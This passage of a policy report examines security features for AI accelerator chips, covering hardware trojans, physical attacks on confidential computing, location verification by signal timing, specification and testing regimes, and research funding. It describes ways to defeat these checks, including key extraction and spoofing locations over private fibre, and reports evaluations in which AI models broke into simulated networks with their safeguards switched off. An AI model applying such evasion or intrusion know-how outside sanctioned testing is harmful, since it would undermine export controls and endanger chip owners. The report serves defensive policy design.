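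There is better evidence that the attack is possible. *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, a 2016 paper by Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, shows that someone at a fab could add one tiny circuit that gives an attacker control after a rare sequence of operations. The team built a processor with this hidden back door. Insiders have also reached sensitive designs. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, did not alter any chips, but prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

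Adding a security feature doesn't solve this problem, because whoever tampers with the chip can tamper with the feature too. A compromised root of trust could sign valid reports. Better checks come from outside the chip. Endres Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, took microscope images of four chips and compared them with design files that they had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the alterations, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made on a 28-nanometre process. The circuits in a 2-nanometre accelerator are far smaller. The imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors could check only a sample.

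Changes to the chip can still make those checks easier. Ansari mentions proposals to use open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose designs outsiders can inspect. He also discusses circuits that derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations in its silicon. The factory would then not have to write a secret key into the chip and risk losing it, but Ansari says the method's security and feasibility need more research.

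Restricting production to trusted factories can rule out the most advanced chips. The US Defense Department tried this approach with its Trusted Foundry programme. In 2018, the programme's most advanced process was 90 nanometres, while commercial foundries were starting to make 7-nanometre chips, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). An accelerator made with the programme's process would have been useless for competitive AI. To address tampering, a government therefore gets more from funding inspection methods and independent design reviews than from paying a firm to add a feature.

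### Attackers who hold the chip

Several of the defences above fail if the attacker can open the server. In 2025, three academic teams published attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each team connected a small device between a server's CPU and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the other two cost less than $1,000 each. The devices let the researchers read or alter data that the processor was supposed to protect. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams also recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with these keys could make a compromised server look genuine.

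These attacks exploited a trade-off between speed and security. An earlier Intel design checked that data returning from memory was authentic and up to date, but Intel dropped the checks because they were too slow for large servers. In response to the 2025 research, Intel and AMD said that the protection they offer doesn't cover physical attacks of this type. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A government that wants protection against them is therefore asking for a new product, and it can't expect vendors to fix the weakness for free as they would a bug.

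AI accelerators are harder to attack in this way because their memory sits inside the same package as the processor. But confidential computing on a GPU also depends on a protected CPU. TEE.fail showed that an attacker who had compromised the CPU's protection could pass off an unprotected GPU workload as a protected one. If a government paid for a tougher GPU package and ignored the CPU's memory, a thief could attack the CPU instead. Location verification is less exposed to these attacks if the GPU signs its replies with its own key.

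The right defense depends on how long an attacker has with the hardware. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone will stop most cloud employees, who may have only a few minutes with a server. Defending against an owner who can spend months with a chip in a laboratory requires either tamper evidence combined with inspections or an enclosure that erases the chip's keys when it detects tampering. Ansari cites the designers of one such enclosure, who expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise. Until then, a government would be wise not to base export decisions entirely on a report from a chip held by a suspected smuggler.

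### How AI-run hacking changes the list

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had given the network, Zero Energy, stronger controls than those in its earlier tests and had not planted a way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

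The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But progress has been very fast. The first model to complete an easier AISI network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Irregular, a security company, has tested models on real software and hardware, which is closer to breaking a chip's firmware than breaking into an office network is. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges Irregular rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. A well-designed root of trust may therefore hold for now, but a government choosing features for chips that will run into the 2030s should assume attackers will have much better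 models.

RAND's attacker levels assume that skill is expensive, and AI weakens that assumption. Five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost would come to $840, which is within RAND's budget for an amateur. The amateur would still need a capable model without safeguards, and a likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that these models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 cyber evaluations and by less in later evaluations, though it cautions that they may not match the most recent advances as quickly. An agency that would once have asked for protection against level 3 should now consider level 4 for anything an attacker can reach over a network.

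Firmware features need particular attention because attackers can use AI to search the code for flaws. A firm has to be able to patch firmware quickly and stop a chip from reverting to an older, vulnerable version. The boot code in a chip's read-only memory can't be patched after manufacture, so it should be short and tested much more thoroughly. Defenders can run the same AI models on their own firmware before release, and at a few hundred dollars a run, they could afford to do it often.

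Adding security features to a chip also makes the computers that support those features more attractive targets. An intruder who stole Nvidia's signing key could write malicious firmware that its GPUs would accept as genuine. With remote licensing, an intruder who controlled the licensing authority could unlock smuggled chips or shut down legitimate ones in hospitals and banks. This risk is a reason to delay remote licensing until its operator can withstand a level 5 attacker. Keeping the signing keys on isolated machines and requiring several people to authorize their use would protect the chips without changing them.

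AI makes physical attacks easier only indirectly. A model may help an inexperienced team plan an attack, but someone still has to open the chip package without ruining the silicon. Protection that forces an attacker to handle every chip individually should therefore stay effective longer than protection that depends on flawless code.

### The resulting list

The table uses RAND's levels for attackers who work remotely or through insiders. An asterisk marks threats whose main remedy should not be a chip feature.

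| Threat | Feature or other remedy | Strength needed | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends chips to a barred country | Location verification with a separate key in each chip | Defeating it costs more than $30,000 per chip | Firmware on recent chips |
| Buyer shows inspectors dummy servers | Attestation during inspections | A replica or relayed reply fails | None on recent GPUs; new inspection procedures |
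| Barred customer rents chips abroad* | Identity checks by the data centre | Finds the customer's real owners | None |
| Owner falsely reports chips as scrapped* | Chip registry and witnessed destruction | Accounts for every chip | None |
| Cloud staff or criminals copy a model | Confidential computing | Level 3, or level 4 over a network | Firmware on recent chips; new silicon on older ones |
| Developer's own staff leak a model* | Access limits and monitoring | Level 3 | None |
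| State agency steals a model* | Facility security and limits on outgoing data, with confidential computing as a further layer | Levels 4 and 5 | New silicon for stronger memory protection |
| Spy alters a design or a chip in production* | Design reviews and destructive inspection of samples | Levels 4 and 5 | None for inspection; new silicon for open roots of trust |
| Owner opens the chip in a laboratory | Tamper evidence with inspections, or an enclosure that erases keys | Months of work with spare chips | New packaging, and new silicon for key erasure |
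| AI-run attack finds a flaw in firmware | Fast updates and a block on old versions | Level 4 | Firmware, and new silicon where chips can't block old versions |
| Intruder steals a firm's signing keys* | Isolated key storage with several approvers | Level 5 | None |

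## How security agencies can write and test a specification

A specification for location verification states how strong it must be, which attackers it must resist, and how a laboratory would test it. A design firm can't build "strong" location verification until these points are settled. No single American agency has all the knowledge, staff and legal power to write a specification for AI accelerators, so several would have to share the work.

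### Who can set requirements

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, probably knows more than any other agency about how states attack hardware. It can set requirements only for national security systems, the computers that handle classified, military or intelligence work. For these systems, it selects commercial encryption algorithms and publishes guidance for vendors (Jenkins, 2026, *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile*).

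NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, covers the rest of the federal government. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, NIST sets the dates for retiring old encryption in ordinary federal systems, while a committee policy and the NSA's own list govern national security systems. NIST can't order Nvidia to do anything, but it publishes drafts and answers comments, which makes its standards easier for foreign customers to accept. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on testing AI models, so NIST's cryptographers would have to supply most of the hardware expertise.

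The Defense Department can write requirements into its contracts, and it accredits suppliers. By early 2024 it had accredited 82, including 16 for foundry services, according to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*. Such accreditation focuses much more on who handles a chip during production than on what the chip can do afterwards.

BIS can make a specification binding on exported chips by writing it into licences, but it has few people to check compliance. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the agency's budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would be enough. They would leave much of the checking to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

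The intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to get chips and what tools those services have. The Energy Department can help too, because its Sandia laboratory has spent decades protecting the electronics in nuclear weapons from tampering. Under the House committee's chip security bill, Commerce would have to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

Someone has to settle disagreements among these agencies, and the Commerce Department is the natural choice because it includes both NIST and BIS. NIST could write the specification with the NSA's help, and BIS could attach consequences to it.

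### Turning secrets into test conditions

Most engineers at chip firms lack security clearances, and the NSA won't publish what it knows about a rival state's laboratory. It can instead publish a requirement that specifies the skills, equipment, sample chips and time an attacker is assumed to have. Suppose the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service had read keys out of a chip's fuses in three weeks with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and images circuits. The unclassified requirement might be that a skilled team with that machine, 20 sample chips and three months can't recover a key. The firm would learn what its chip has to withstand, but not who carried out the attack, which chip they attacked, or how the NSA found out.

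Evaluators of bank-card chips already score each attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples it needs, and a chip passes if every attack they find scores above a set level. RAND's five levels of attacker could serve as a starting point for accelerators, but a laboratory would need each level stated in hours and machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that AI companies seeking protection against states will need advice from their own countries' intelligence and security agencies. Chip firms will probably need it too.

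Secret advice has both helped and harmed security, sometimes in the same product. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement. Its designers arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist a powerful attack, and the NSA asked them to keep the attack secret. Academics rediscovered it only around 1990, and found that DES resisted it well. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders could see from the start that the key was short, but for 15 years they couldn't tell whether the tables strengthened the cipher or hid a weakness.

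### Three schemes that already exist

Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of computing products. A group of agencies, firms and laboratories first writes a protection profile, which lists the threats to one type of product and the functions and tests it needs. A firm then explains how its product meets the profile and hires an accredited laboratory to test the product. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and publishes a certificate. In the United States, this authority is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs.

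Once a profile exists, NIAP expects laboratories to finish evaluating a product in about six months. Its profiles cover products such as operating systems, phones and network equipment, so an accelerator would need a new one. Authors could borrow from existing profiles for security chips. A certificate applies only to the version and settings that the laboratory tested. Firms also hire the laboratories that evaluate their products.

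Even demanding evaluations miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered signing keys from Infineon security chips, including those in YubiKeys, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. An owner who did the same to an accelerator could copy the key it uses to prove its location.

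FIPS 140-3 covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product that holds keys and performs encryption. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency jointly run the validation programme. An accredited laboratory tests the algorithms and then the module, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The standard has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, while Level 4 requires the module to detect an intrusion and erase its keys.

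The review is slow. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* cites early 2024 estimates from two companies, one of an average of 579 days for a validation and the other of 542 days for the government's queue alone. In the reference case, a firm that waited 542 days to start selling would lose about $13 billion of its $18 billion gross profit if it never recovered the missed sales. A government should therefore validate the root of trust separately, early enough for the firm to reuse it in several generations of chips. The delay also discourages repairs, because fixing a flaw changes the module, and the firm may have to choose for a while between a certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without certification.

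**CNSA 2.0** is the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems, which it published in 2022. The algorithms are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the signatures that most chips use today. Using longer keys with the old algorithms won't do, according to NSA (2024). For firmware signatures, the list names two schemes, LMS and XMSS, and for other signatures one called ML-DSA-87. Stern (2026) gives the default timetable:

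| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use the new algorithms |
| 2030 | All equipment in these systems should support them |
| 2031 | The systems themselves should be quantum-resistant |
| 2035 | NIST's proposed date for disallowing vulnerable public-key algorithms |

From January 2028, NIAP will also refuse to evaluate products that don't comply, and from January 2029 it will stop listing them, according to atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*. The NSA allows exceptions, such as for systems it has already approved under an existing profile.

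The list gave firms more than four years' notice before the first purchasing deadline, about as long as CNAS's upper estimate for developing new hardware. That notice matters most for a chip's permanent boot code. But an accelerator in a Malaysian data centre isn't a national security system, so the list affects it only if the chip's maker sells the same design to the Pentagon. The list also deals with the mathematics of a signature, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether someone with a microscope could read the signing key.

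### Results or designs

CNSA 2.0 specifies a design by naming the algorithms a firm must use, whereas the House committee's chip security bill specifies a result. The bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a barred destination, and leaves the choice of technique open.

A specification that states the required result, rather than the design, lets firms find a cheaper method. Nvidia and AMD have different roots of trust, and a required circuit that suited one might delay the other by a month. A required design can also preserve a mistake. GPS, for example, is a poor way to verify a chip's location, because researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and the real signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can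 “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Someone writing a location requirement in a hurry might still choose GPS because it is familiar and accurate to a few metres.

Results are harder to test, though. A laboratory cannot measure "reliable", so a specification needs a number, and somebody has to justify that number. CSIS suggests that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95 per cent compliance. For the million chips in the reference case, that would leave 50,000 unaccounted for, as many as Nvidia failed to find at Megaspeed's sites.

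For most features, an agency should specify the result the feature must achieve and the budget of the attacker it must withstand. The agency should prescribe a design only where parts have to work together or where non-experts usually make mistakes. Both reasons apply to signature algorithms, so the agency should name which ones to use, but it should leave the layout of a security processor to the chipmaker because neither reason applies.

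### A location specification, worked through

Location by timed signal is a good test of this approach, because part of it is simple physics. The server times the chip's signed reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so:

**maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds**

Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the figure to 100 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply then means a distance of at most 1,000 km instead of 1,500 km.

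The choice between these two speeds can change the result of a location check. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example, based on real network measurements, in which a server in Osaka checks two chips. A chip in Tokyo would reply in about 9.3 milliseconds, which at the speed of fibre puts it within 933 km and so outside China. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48 milliseconds and could be up to 4,848 km away, so the server couldn't rule out China. At the full speed of light, the Tokyo chip's limit grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the Tokyo chip's reply would no longer rule out China. A server in Tokyo could still rule it out, because a reply in 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 300 km.

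A smuggler could in principle use radio or lasers, which are faster than fibre, though IAPS thinks this would take great effort. A stricter limit on delay would account for these faster links, but it produces more false alarms because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. From some experiments with real connections, IAPS guessed that honest chips might fail the stricter limit more than half the time. As an example of how poorly delay tracks distance, IAPS notes that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

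A later implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would calibrate each server against ordinary traffic, using a curve that covers about 95 per cent of observed cases. This gives tighter estimates, but a private line can be faster than ordinary traffic, which would make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS puts the rent for a strand of unused fibre at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, a line spanning the distance from Shanghai to Osaka would cost $85,000 to $1.3 million a month, which a ring with $510 million worth of servers could afford. Calibrated estimates are useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but the specification should use the speed of light to clear chips, and put servers close enough for chips at their declared locations to pass.

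In Malaysia, for example, an agency would base the limit on the distance to China. The nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, nearly 1,900 km away. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds, it must be within 1,800 km of the server, and so outside China. The 12 milliseconds include the time the chip takes to sign its reply, so if signing took 5 milliseconds, only 7 would be left for the signal to travel there and back. The server shouldn't subtract a standard allowance for signing, because a cheater who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to place the chip farther away. Signing time is also hard to plan for with the ML-DSA algorithm, which repeats its calculation a varying number of times before it gets a valid signature. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a method in 1993 that keeps signing out of the timed exchange.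 The device commits to a secret, gives very fast replies based on it, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

An owner can always slow a chip's replies, so a slow reply proves very little. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that enforcement needs honest servers nearby. A specification should therefore have two outcomes, "cleared" and "not cleared", and treat "not cleared" as a reason to look further.

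#### Protecting the key

The timing proves the location of the device that signed the response, but that device is sure to be the chip only if nobody has copied the chip's key. A smuggler with a copy could use a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to sign responses for a GPU in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might extract keys from current GPUs with focused ion beams or laser microscopes.

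One proposal is to identify a chip by small manufacturing differences. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs from chip to chip. A server sends a new starting number each time, so an old answer can't be reused. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

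The fingerprinting method isn't ready to be included in a specification. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km of distance. Tee and Happel also say that the fingerprints need testing on far more chips, at different temperatures, over the life of a GPU and against several rounds of attack. For now, a fingerprint could serve as a second check on a chip whose key looks suspicious.

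A tamper-proof enclosure would protect the key more directly, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to two years to develop one that holds the accelerator and a secure processor, and another year to mass-produce it and retrofit existing chips. Agencies shouldn't delay the first specification until then. It can require each chip to have its own key that the host CPU can't read. On most accelerators the CPU has to handle the network connection, but it only needs to pass on messages that the GPU has already signed.

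#### Privacy and failed checks

The server has to record which chip replied and how long the reply took. The specification should prohibit collecting the customer's data, the model or the street address, none of which the check requires, and should limit who sees the results. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the House bill, says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A Malaysian customer might still worry about what an American company would give the US government on request. Deleting the records of passed checks after a few months would reassure that customer more than a promise would.

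Some chips will fail a location check for innocent reasons, such as a firewall blocking the server or a broken cable. Under the implementation plan, each server would take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, and a chip would be flagged only after a suspicious pattern over hours or days. Avellar and Grunewald describe possible follow-ups, including a live video tour in which an auditor tells staff which rack to open. They suggest making the instructions unpredictable because AI can now fake video. The owner could also be asked to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline short enough to make it hard to fetch the chip from another country first. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study they cite, so an occasional request should cause little disruption.

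Timed signals can locate a chip only when it is switched on and connected, so they can't find one in a warehouse or a lorry. The specification should therefore set a date by which a newly exported chip must first report.

The table restates these points as requirements that a laboratory could test. The figures are illustrative, except for the Kuala Lumpur limit and the $30,000 from the threat table.

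| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Reply to a new random number within 12 ms of a server in Kuala Lumpur | Testers with fast private links can't clear a chip more than 1,800 km away |
| Honest chips | 99% of chips at approved sites pass at least once a week | Three-month trial in working data centres |
| Key | A separate key for each chip, unreadable by the host CPU | With 20 chips and three months, testers can't find a way to copy further keys for under $30,000 each |
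| Firmware | No return to a version with a known flaw | Testers try to install old, correctly signed versions |
| Privacy | Server keeps only the chip's identity, the time and the result, for 90 days | Outside audit of the server's code and records |
| Failure | Repeat checks for 14 days, then a video tour, return request or visit; no automatic shutdown | Exercise with chips that testers disconnect or hide |

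### The Clipper chip

The NSA has specified security hardware for the public before, and it went badly. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed encryption chip for telephones. Each chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both and listen in. To allow this, every call began with a block of data that identified the chip and contained the encrypted key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call if the block's checksum was wrong.

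The encryption algorithm was secret, but the NSA let five outside cryptographers examine it, and in 1993 they reported finding no weakness. Their report covered the algorithm but not the access system around it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a card that used the same system and found that the checksum was only 16 bits long. A computer could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. A criminal could then use the NSA's encryption without giving investigators access. Few customers outside government wanted the chip anyway, and by 1996 the government had abandoned the plan.

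Blaze quickly found the flaw in the checksum that the NSA and its chosen reviewers had missed or left alone. An open review of the whole system would have exposed it before anyone made a chip. For accelerators, such a review means publishing the protocol, the server's code and preferably the design of the root of trust, and keeping only the keys secret.

The copies of the keys damaged Clipper's reputation even more than the flaw did, because every buyer had to trust the government with them. Location verification can avoid this problem because the chip keeps its private key, and the server checks the signature with a public key that would be useless to a thief. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly distinguishes checking where a chip is from reading what its owner writes. Clipper is a fairer comparison for remote licensing, where an authority does hold a secret that controls other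 people's machines.

CNAS contrasts Clipper with the iPhone's security module, which customers accept because it serves them. But people still distrust the NSA, and not only because of Clipper. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the agency had put a back door into a random number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard, and NIST dropped the generator the next year. A foreign buyer who remembers this won't accept a design on the NSA's word alone. The agency can still help a great deal by trying to break other people's designs and reporting the flaws it finds. If it proposes a change to a design, outsiders should be able to check the reason for it.

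### Attack first, pay later

Hiring people to break a chip is cheap compared with building one. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited outsiders to attack experimental processors with new hardware defences. More than 580 researchers spent about 13,000 hours on them and found ten vulnerabilities. However, they worked remotely, so the exercise showed little about how well the defences would resist an owner who could attack the chip in a laboratory.

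Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, ran a more relevant contest. In August 2024 it offered a prize to anyone who could read a secret stored in the fuses of its new RP2350 chip, and four entrants succeeded within months. Some disturbed the chip's power supply or fired a laser at it, and a team from the security company IOActive read the fuses with a focused ion beam. An accelerator would probably take longer to break, since the RP2350 is a far simpler chip that costs about a dollar. But the contest cost Raspberry Pi less than $100,000 in prizes, and the company used the results to improve the chip.

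Formal verification can find flaws that attackers miss. Engineers write down what a circuit or program must never do, such as releasing a key, and prove mathematically that it never will, with a computer checking every step. In 2009 an Australian team finished such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. Few firms would verify anything large if it took that much labor per line of code.

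AI is lowering the cost of formal proofs, because a model can write the long, tedious parts. Nobody has to trust the model if a computer checks the result. In 2024, Nvidia researchers published a benchmark for how well language models write formal descriptions of circuits. A chip's permanent boot code is the obvious place to start using proofs. People still have to check that a proof covers the right property. A proof also assumes that the circuit behaves as designed, and an attacker can make that assumption false by jolting the power supply. Agencies should therefore specify both a proof and a test attack on the chip.

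Whoever pays the testers should want them to find flaws. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, the chip firm pays the testing laboratory, so a laboratory known for finding problems may lose business. When the government subsidises a feature, it could pay the laboratory directly and add a bonus for each serious flaw the laboratory finds.

The firm should get its incentive only when the chip passes its tests. In the reference case, the government might pay $60 million of the $310 million shortfall when the design passes a proof and a simulated attack, $190 million when finished chips survive the laboratory, and the last $60 million after a year in use with no unrepaired break. If the firm had to wait two years to recover its $200 million of engineering costs, it would want about $42 million more to make up for the delay, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If it also saw a one-in-five chance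 of failing and getting nothing, it would want that total raised by a quarter. Publishing a clear test before the design starts reduces the extra it wants for the risk of failing, because the firm can judge its chances.

### Which chips can hold the features

In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher argues that the discussion of "trusted" chips may be a distraction. Microprocessors, microcontrollers and permanent memory could hold security features, he writes, but they make up only 20 to 30 per cent of the semiconductor market. Most other chips, such as sensors and power regulators, have too little computing power and memory. Giving every chip a tamper-proof identity would cost too much in most cases.

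This is a good argument against a rule for all semiconductors, but it barely applies to accelerators. CSIS itself counts advanced AI chips as microprocessors, and Nvidia's AI chips already have a root of trust and a key in their fuses. An extra $30 of hardware would be absurd on a sensor that sells for 50 cents, but it is only 0.1 per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

The objection does apply to the power regulators and other simple parts on an accelerator's board, which can't prove anything about themselves. An owner can replace a regulator and use the replacement to disrupt the chip's voltage, much as some of the RP2350's attackers did. The specification should therefore assume that everything outside the chip's package is hostile.

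Schumacher also complains that governments use one word for several goals. Protecting the Pentagon's chips from foreign spies concerns what comes into a country, he notes, while export control concerns what leaves it. He recommends agreeing on specific objectives and using existing tools for each. A specification that covers only location verification, and defines the attacker and test for it, is consistent with that advice.

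### Standards that allies would accept

If America, Britain and Japan each set different tests, a chip firm might need different firmware for each country, and foreign customers may distrust a test that only Americans run. Common Criteria offers part of a solution, because about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates under it. They include Malaysia and Singapore, two of the places through which smugglers have allegedly moved chips. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those issued by other members.

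Members of the agreement generally recognise only basic evaluations or those based on a jointly written profile. Neither kind covers the hardest physical attacks, which are what accelerators most need to be tested against. A smaller group of European countries does recognise tests against these attacks for smart cards and similar devices. Laboratories in these countries have decades of experience in opening chips, so the United States would gain skill as well as credibility by asking a Dutch or German laboratory to test an American accelerator.

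Engineers are already working on shared formats for proof of location, and two drafts have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. IETF's *geoAR* (2026) defines a way to report a device's location, including one calculated from signal times in fibre, but doesn't settle whether the evidence is reliable. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026) would let a company prove that its software runs only on approved machines within an approved area. Companies have their own reasons to want such proof, such as showing that customers' data hasn't left the country, so some might pay for a location feature built to a common format.

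Belfield proposes going much further, with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without certified regulation of advanced AI couldn't import the best chips. The agreement would begin with unique identities and a registry, then add random audits, and only later require features on the chips. He thinks such institutions could take years or decades to build. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could start writing a joint protection profile for accelerators under the existing agreement, without a treaty.

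## Research grants and prototype funding for chip designers

A specification defines what a design firm should build, and public research money can pay for the first version. The American and British governments have funded secure processors since 2010. Several of the prototypes worked well, but none of the prototypes described here has become a standard part of a mass-market chip.

### How the money arrives and who owns the design

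An agency can pay a firm to do research under a contract, or share the cost with the firm. It can offer a prize for a design that works. It can fund a shared test chip, on which several research teams put their circuits to split the cost of the masks (the stencils for printing a chip). Or it can fund a research consortium of companies and universities. The table gives the usual American rules on who owns the results.

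| Route | Who pays | Who owns the design |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Government | The firm keeps its patents. The government can use the inventions for free and, under defence rules, give the design files to anyone |
| Cost sharing | Government and firm | The firm keeps its patents. For about five years, the government can share the files only for its own work |
| Prize | Firm first, then government if the firm wins | The firm, unless it agrees otherwise in writing |
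| Shared test chip | Government, or the teams together | Each team owns its own circuit |
| Consortium | Government and members | Depends on the membership agreement. Often the inventor owns the result and other members get a licence |

A leading chip firm is unlikely to accept a contract that lets the government hand its design files to a rival. The Defense Department can avoid this problem with an "other transaction", an agreement that is exempt from most contracting rules and lets the parties negotiate who owns the design. But a firm that owns a design can shelve it. American law lets agencies force the owner of a publicly funded patent to license it if the owner isn't using it, but agencies went more than 40 years without using that power.

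### Two DARPA programmes

In 2017, DARPA started a programme called SSITH to build processors that block common software attacks in hardware. DARPA (2017) planned for it to last 39 months and hoped that such protection would become standard in both military and commercial chips. The agency's published summary gives no total budget, but one contract, with the engineering laboratory Draper, was worth up to $9.8 million, according to Microwaves & RF. The teams mostly built their processors on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Outsiders attacked these processors in DARPA's 2020 contest.

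Lockheed Martin's design, HARD, was the easiest to add to an existing chip. It leaves the main processor unchanged and adds circuits that monitor the processor's instructions for signs of an attack. Customers can choose how many of these circuits to include. DARPA (2021) expected the company to spend two years putting HARD into a chip with a two-core Arm processor.

It is hard to tell whether SSITH reached the market. Route Fifty's *DARPA hardware-based security holding up against white-hat hackers* (2020) reports that the programme's manager said commercial chip designs were already using the technology. DARPA's *SSITH*, the agency's page on the completed programme, repeats the claim, but neither source names a chip. DARPA had good reason to advertise a popular product, so any commercial use was probably small.

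DARPA launched AISS soon afterwards to make security quicker to add. Its manager, Serge Leef, said that a modern chip took six to nine months to design and twice as long if it had to be secure, according to EE World's *DARPA seeks to make scalable on-chip security pervasive*. He thought large firms could afford the extra work but smaller ones could not. AISS therefore paid for design software that would add security automatically. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA selects teams for AISS program* reports that the goal was to cut one stage of secure design from a year to a week.

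Two teams worked on DARPA's AISS programme, one led by the design software company Synopsys and the other by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Arm, Boeing and IBM also took part. Synopsys (2020) described the programme as lasting four years. Maryland researchers received $4.96 million, according to the University of Maryland's *$4.96M for Maryland researchers in DARPA AISS semiconductor security project*. No mass-market chip is publicly credited to AISS, but its aim was still good because delay is very expensive for a large firm.

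### Morello, the prototype that worked

Britain came closer to getting a new security feature into mainstream processors. Its Digital Security by Design programme, which began in 2019, paid for a prototype based on CHERI, a method of memory protection. The University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI had developed CHERI over more than a decade under three DARPA programmes, according to *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* by Watson, Moore and colleagues.

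Ordinary programs find data with pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory. If a program has a bug, an attacker may be able to change a pointer and read a password stored elsewhere. CHERI replaces each pointer with a "capability", which also records how much memory the program may reach from that location and whether it may change the contents. The processor blocks any access that breaks these limits. Errors of this kind account for about 70 per cent of reported software vulnerabilities, according to the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

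The UK government funded the work because chipmakers wouldn't build a processor that had no software, programmers wouldn't write software for a processor that didn't exist, and customers weren't asking for either. The programme had £70 million of public money, and other parts of government added £30 million. UKRI also counts £238 million of private investment, but £132 million of that is related research by companies such as Google and Microsoft, which might have done some of it anyway. The remaining £106 million or so, mostly from Arm, went into the funded projects themselves and roughly matched the public money.

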